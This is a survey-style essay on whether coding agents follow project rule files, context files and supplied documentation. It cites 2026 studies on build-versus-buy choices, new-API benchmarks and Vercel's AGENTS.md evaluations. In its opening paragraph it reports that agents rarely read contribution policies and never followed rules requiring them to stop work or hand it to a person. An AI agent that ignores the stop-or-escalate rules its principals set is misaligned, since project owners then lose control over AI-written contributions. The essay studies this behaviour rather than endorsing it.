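A rule can't work if the agent never reads it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave agents tasks in projects with policies on AI-written code. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the prompt quoted a rule about disclosing AI use, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance rose from 37% to 77%. But no agent ever followed the rules that required it to refuse the work or hand it to a person. Agents appear to follow rules about how to do a task much more easily than rules that tell them to stop.

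Rules can also become outdated, just as popular answers do. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. It also cites ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. YUL's hook does something similar for version numbers. A check doesn't depend on the model's memory, but someone still has to write the rule in a form that software can test. This is easy for "use the latest release" and hard for "use code that a beginner can read".

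### Rules about building or adopting

An agent's default choice between writing a feature itself and adding an outside library has larger consequences. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla et al., 2026) is a registered plan to test whether context files change this choice. Claude Code and Codex will work on five projects, such as a web server and a message broker, in both Python and JavaScript. The study will mainly compare runs with no context file, runs with a file that favours existing libraries and runs with a file that favours custom code.

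The plan has nine hypotheses. One is that an explicit prohibition works better than a preference. Another, which concerns popular answers, is that agents will concentrate on a few libraries when the instructions ask for a library without naming one. This hypothesis counts as supported if, for most of the features, one library takes more than half of the choices and is the same for both agents and both languages. Requiring the same library in both languages is strict, since Python and JavaScript seldom share libraries.

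The study's results don't seem to have appeared yet. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, from November 2026, still cites it as a protocol. The closest evidence so far is an earlier survey by Ong and Vikati, which Lulla and colleagues summarise. In that survey, Claude Code built its own solution in 12% of 2,430 responses, and its choice of database library switched completely from Prisma to Drizzle between one model version and the next. Such a sudden switch probably reflects changes in the model's training more than changes in what programmers use.

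### Documentation in the prompt

A rule can tell a model to use a new function, but the model may not know how to call it. Ashik and colleagues tested models on Python libraries that had changed. Full documentation raised the share of programs that at least tried to use the change, from 74.6% to 92.9%. Changes to existing functions were the hardest, perhaps because the new version differs only slightly from the one the model learned.

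Ashik and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the same request. Asking the model to reason before writing raised the share of programs that ran from 66% to only 68%. Also asking it to check its code against the documentation afterwards raised the share to 74%. Models often made their answers worse when they reviewed them without new information, but here they had the documentation to compare the code with. All the models in this test had training data from before 2024.

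Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of documentation in *NovelAPIBench*. They selected 1,670 tasks that each required a new or changed Python function and that a small Qwen model had failed three times without help. The table shows how many the model solved when the prompt included information about the right function.

| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
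| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

Examples also helped more than names and parameters for the five other models tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. A rule worked better than an example in *Precedent or Intent?* because the agents could already write both versions and needed to know which to choose. The Qwen model did not know how to write the call, which an example shows better than a description.

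Documentation also helps less when software has to find it. When Liu and colleagues had software search a collection and put the five best matches in the prompt, the share of solved tasks fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even on tasks where the search found the right function, the model did 6.4 percentage points worse than with that function's documentation alone. The other matches may have distracted it, or the search may have returned only part of what it needed.

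An agent that can look up documentation may not do so. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports how a coding agent performed on tests of new functions in Next.js, the company's web framework. The agent passed 53% of the tests without documentation. It did no better when the documentation was available as a "skill", a package of instructions it could open when needed, because in 56% of cases it never opened the skill. An instruction to use the skill raised the pass rate to 79%. The rate reached 100% when the context file held an index of the documentation and told the agent to prefer the documentation to what it remembered from training.

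Vercel tested its own product, and a perfect score suggests that the test was fairly easy with the right pages at hand. Still, the comparison supports putting a short pointer to the documentation where the agent always sees it. Next.js now automatically adds an instruction to AGENTS.md for agents to read the documentation for the installed version before they write code.

### When the user doesn't know the better answer

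Most of these methods require someone to know which rule to write or which page to supply. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) propose having an agent attempt each task twice, once with a stated policy on outside packages and once without it, and scoring both attempts against that policy. The difference in scores would show how much agents rely on being told the policy. They have not yet published results for this comparison.

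In a preliminary study of public projects, agents adding or updating a package chose a version with a known security flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. In 87% of the cases where agents chose a flawed version, a fixed one was already available. The agents and people may have worked on different tasks, so the gap is less informative than the number of avoidable mistakes.

A user who can't name the better answer can ask the model for several designs before it writes any code. The teacher might ask for three ways to format byte counts and what a reader has to know to follow each one. A useful reply would list logarithms for one method, loops and division for another, and an outside library for the third. The teacher could then choose the loop without having thought of it first.

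The evidence for this approach is indirect. Verbalized sampling produced more varied answers by asking for a list, but mainly in creative writing. The models that Twist and colleagues tested chose languages closer to their own recommendations when they ranked the options before writing code, but they did not offer the user a choice. In SlopCodeBench, the plan-first prompt lowered the share of checkpoints passed, so planning does not always help. A list of designs is at least quicker to read than the complete programs that best-of-n sampling produces.

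The benefit depends on whether the list contains a suitable design and whether the user recognises it. Suppose the model writes the loop 30% of the time by default. If its lists include the loop 90% of the time, and the teacher picks it from 90% of those lists, the teacher gets the loop 81% of the time. The choice is easy for teachers because they know what their students can read. Someone who wants a trading platform and has never compared programming languages would have to rely on the model's description of each option. That could still be an improvement, because most of the models that wrote the platform in Python recommended C++ when asked.
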